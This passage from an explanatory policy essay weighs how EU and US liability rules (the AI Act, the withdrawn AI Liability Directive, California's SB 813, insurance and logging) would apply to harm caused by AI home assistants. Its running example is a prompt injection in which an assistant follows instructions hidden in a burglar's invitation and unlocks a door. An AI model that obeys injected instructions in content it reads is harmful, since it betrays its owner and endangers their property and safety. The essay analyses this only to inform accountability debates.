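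European politicians disagree about whether the current rules are enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in an October 2026 debate. They want AI companies to answer for harm as makers of other products do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not give Maria a claim for compensation.

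Full strict liability would make a company pay for certain harms without proof of a defect. This would spare Maria from having to argue about how safe an assistant should be. But a company might respond by removing useful functions, including some that help disabled people live alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a narrower liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That scheme might not cover an assistant that only follows instructions in a burglar's invitation.

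The European Commission proposed a different approach in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The directive would have applied to losses covered by national negligence law, so it might have helped Maria with the necklace. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and his criticism is justified for thefts of this kind.

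Fault-based liability works well only if someone can reconstruct what went wrong. Requiring companies to log what their assistants do would protect careful companies as well as victims, because a log could show that a user had ignored a clear warning. Storing the logs on the user's device for a limited time would reduce the privacy risk.

Under SB 813, a California bill from 2025, courts would have presumed that the maker of an AI system was not liable if a state-approved private body had certified the system. Victims could have challenged this presumption. The idea gives companies a reason to seek outside review, but a certificate could become outdated as soon as someone found a new attack.

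*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on failures of AI agents, reports that some legal scholars would also let courts take profits that companies earned unjustly at other people's expense. This remedy could deter a company from selling an assistant it knows to be unsafe, but it fits Maria's case poorly because the company earned almost nothing from unlocking one door.

Insurance would help victims who win their case against someone who cannot pay. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would currently struggle to set fair premiums for home assistants, because nobody has published how often the assistants cause harm.

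Maria's home insurance may not help either, since some policies cover theft only if there are signs of forced entry. If her insurer does pay, the European directive lets it pursue the manufacturer in her place for any damage the directive covers. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims could afford experts who would be too expensive for one burglary victim.

For household assistants, better logs should come before strict liability. Even under that rule, Maria would have to show that the assistant opened the door, and insurers need the same evidence to price the risk. With better logs, strict liability for a short list of dangerous actions, such as unlocking doors, would be easier to apply and less likely to discourage harmless functions.

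### Has a court decided such a case?

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a prompt injection that led to physical harm. Such a ruling would be surprising, because no malicious attack of this kind on a person's home or health data is publicly known. But settlements and arbitration are usually private, and lower courts do not publish every judgment. *Agents of Chaos* calls the lack of established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents an open challenge.

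Future European rulings should be easier to find because the liability directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts. The Commission must collect these judgments in a public database. A case that settles or ends in a lower court may never appear there.
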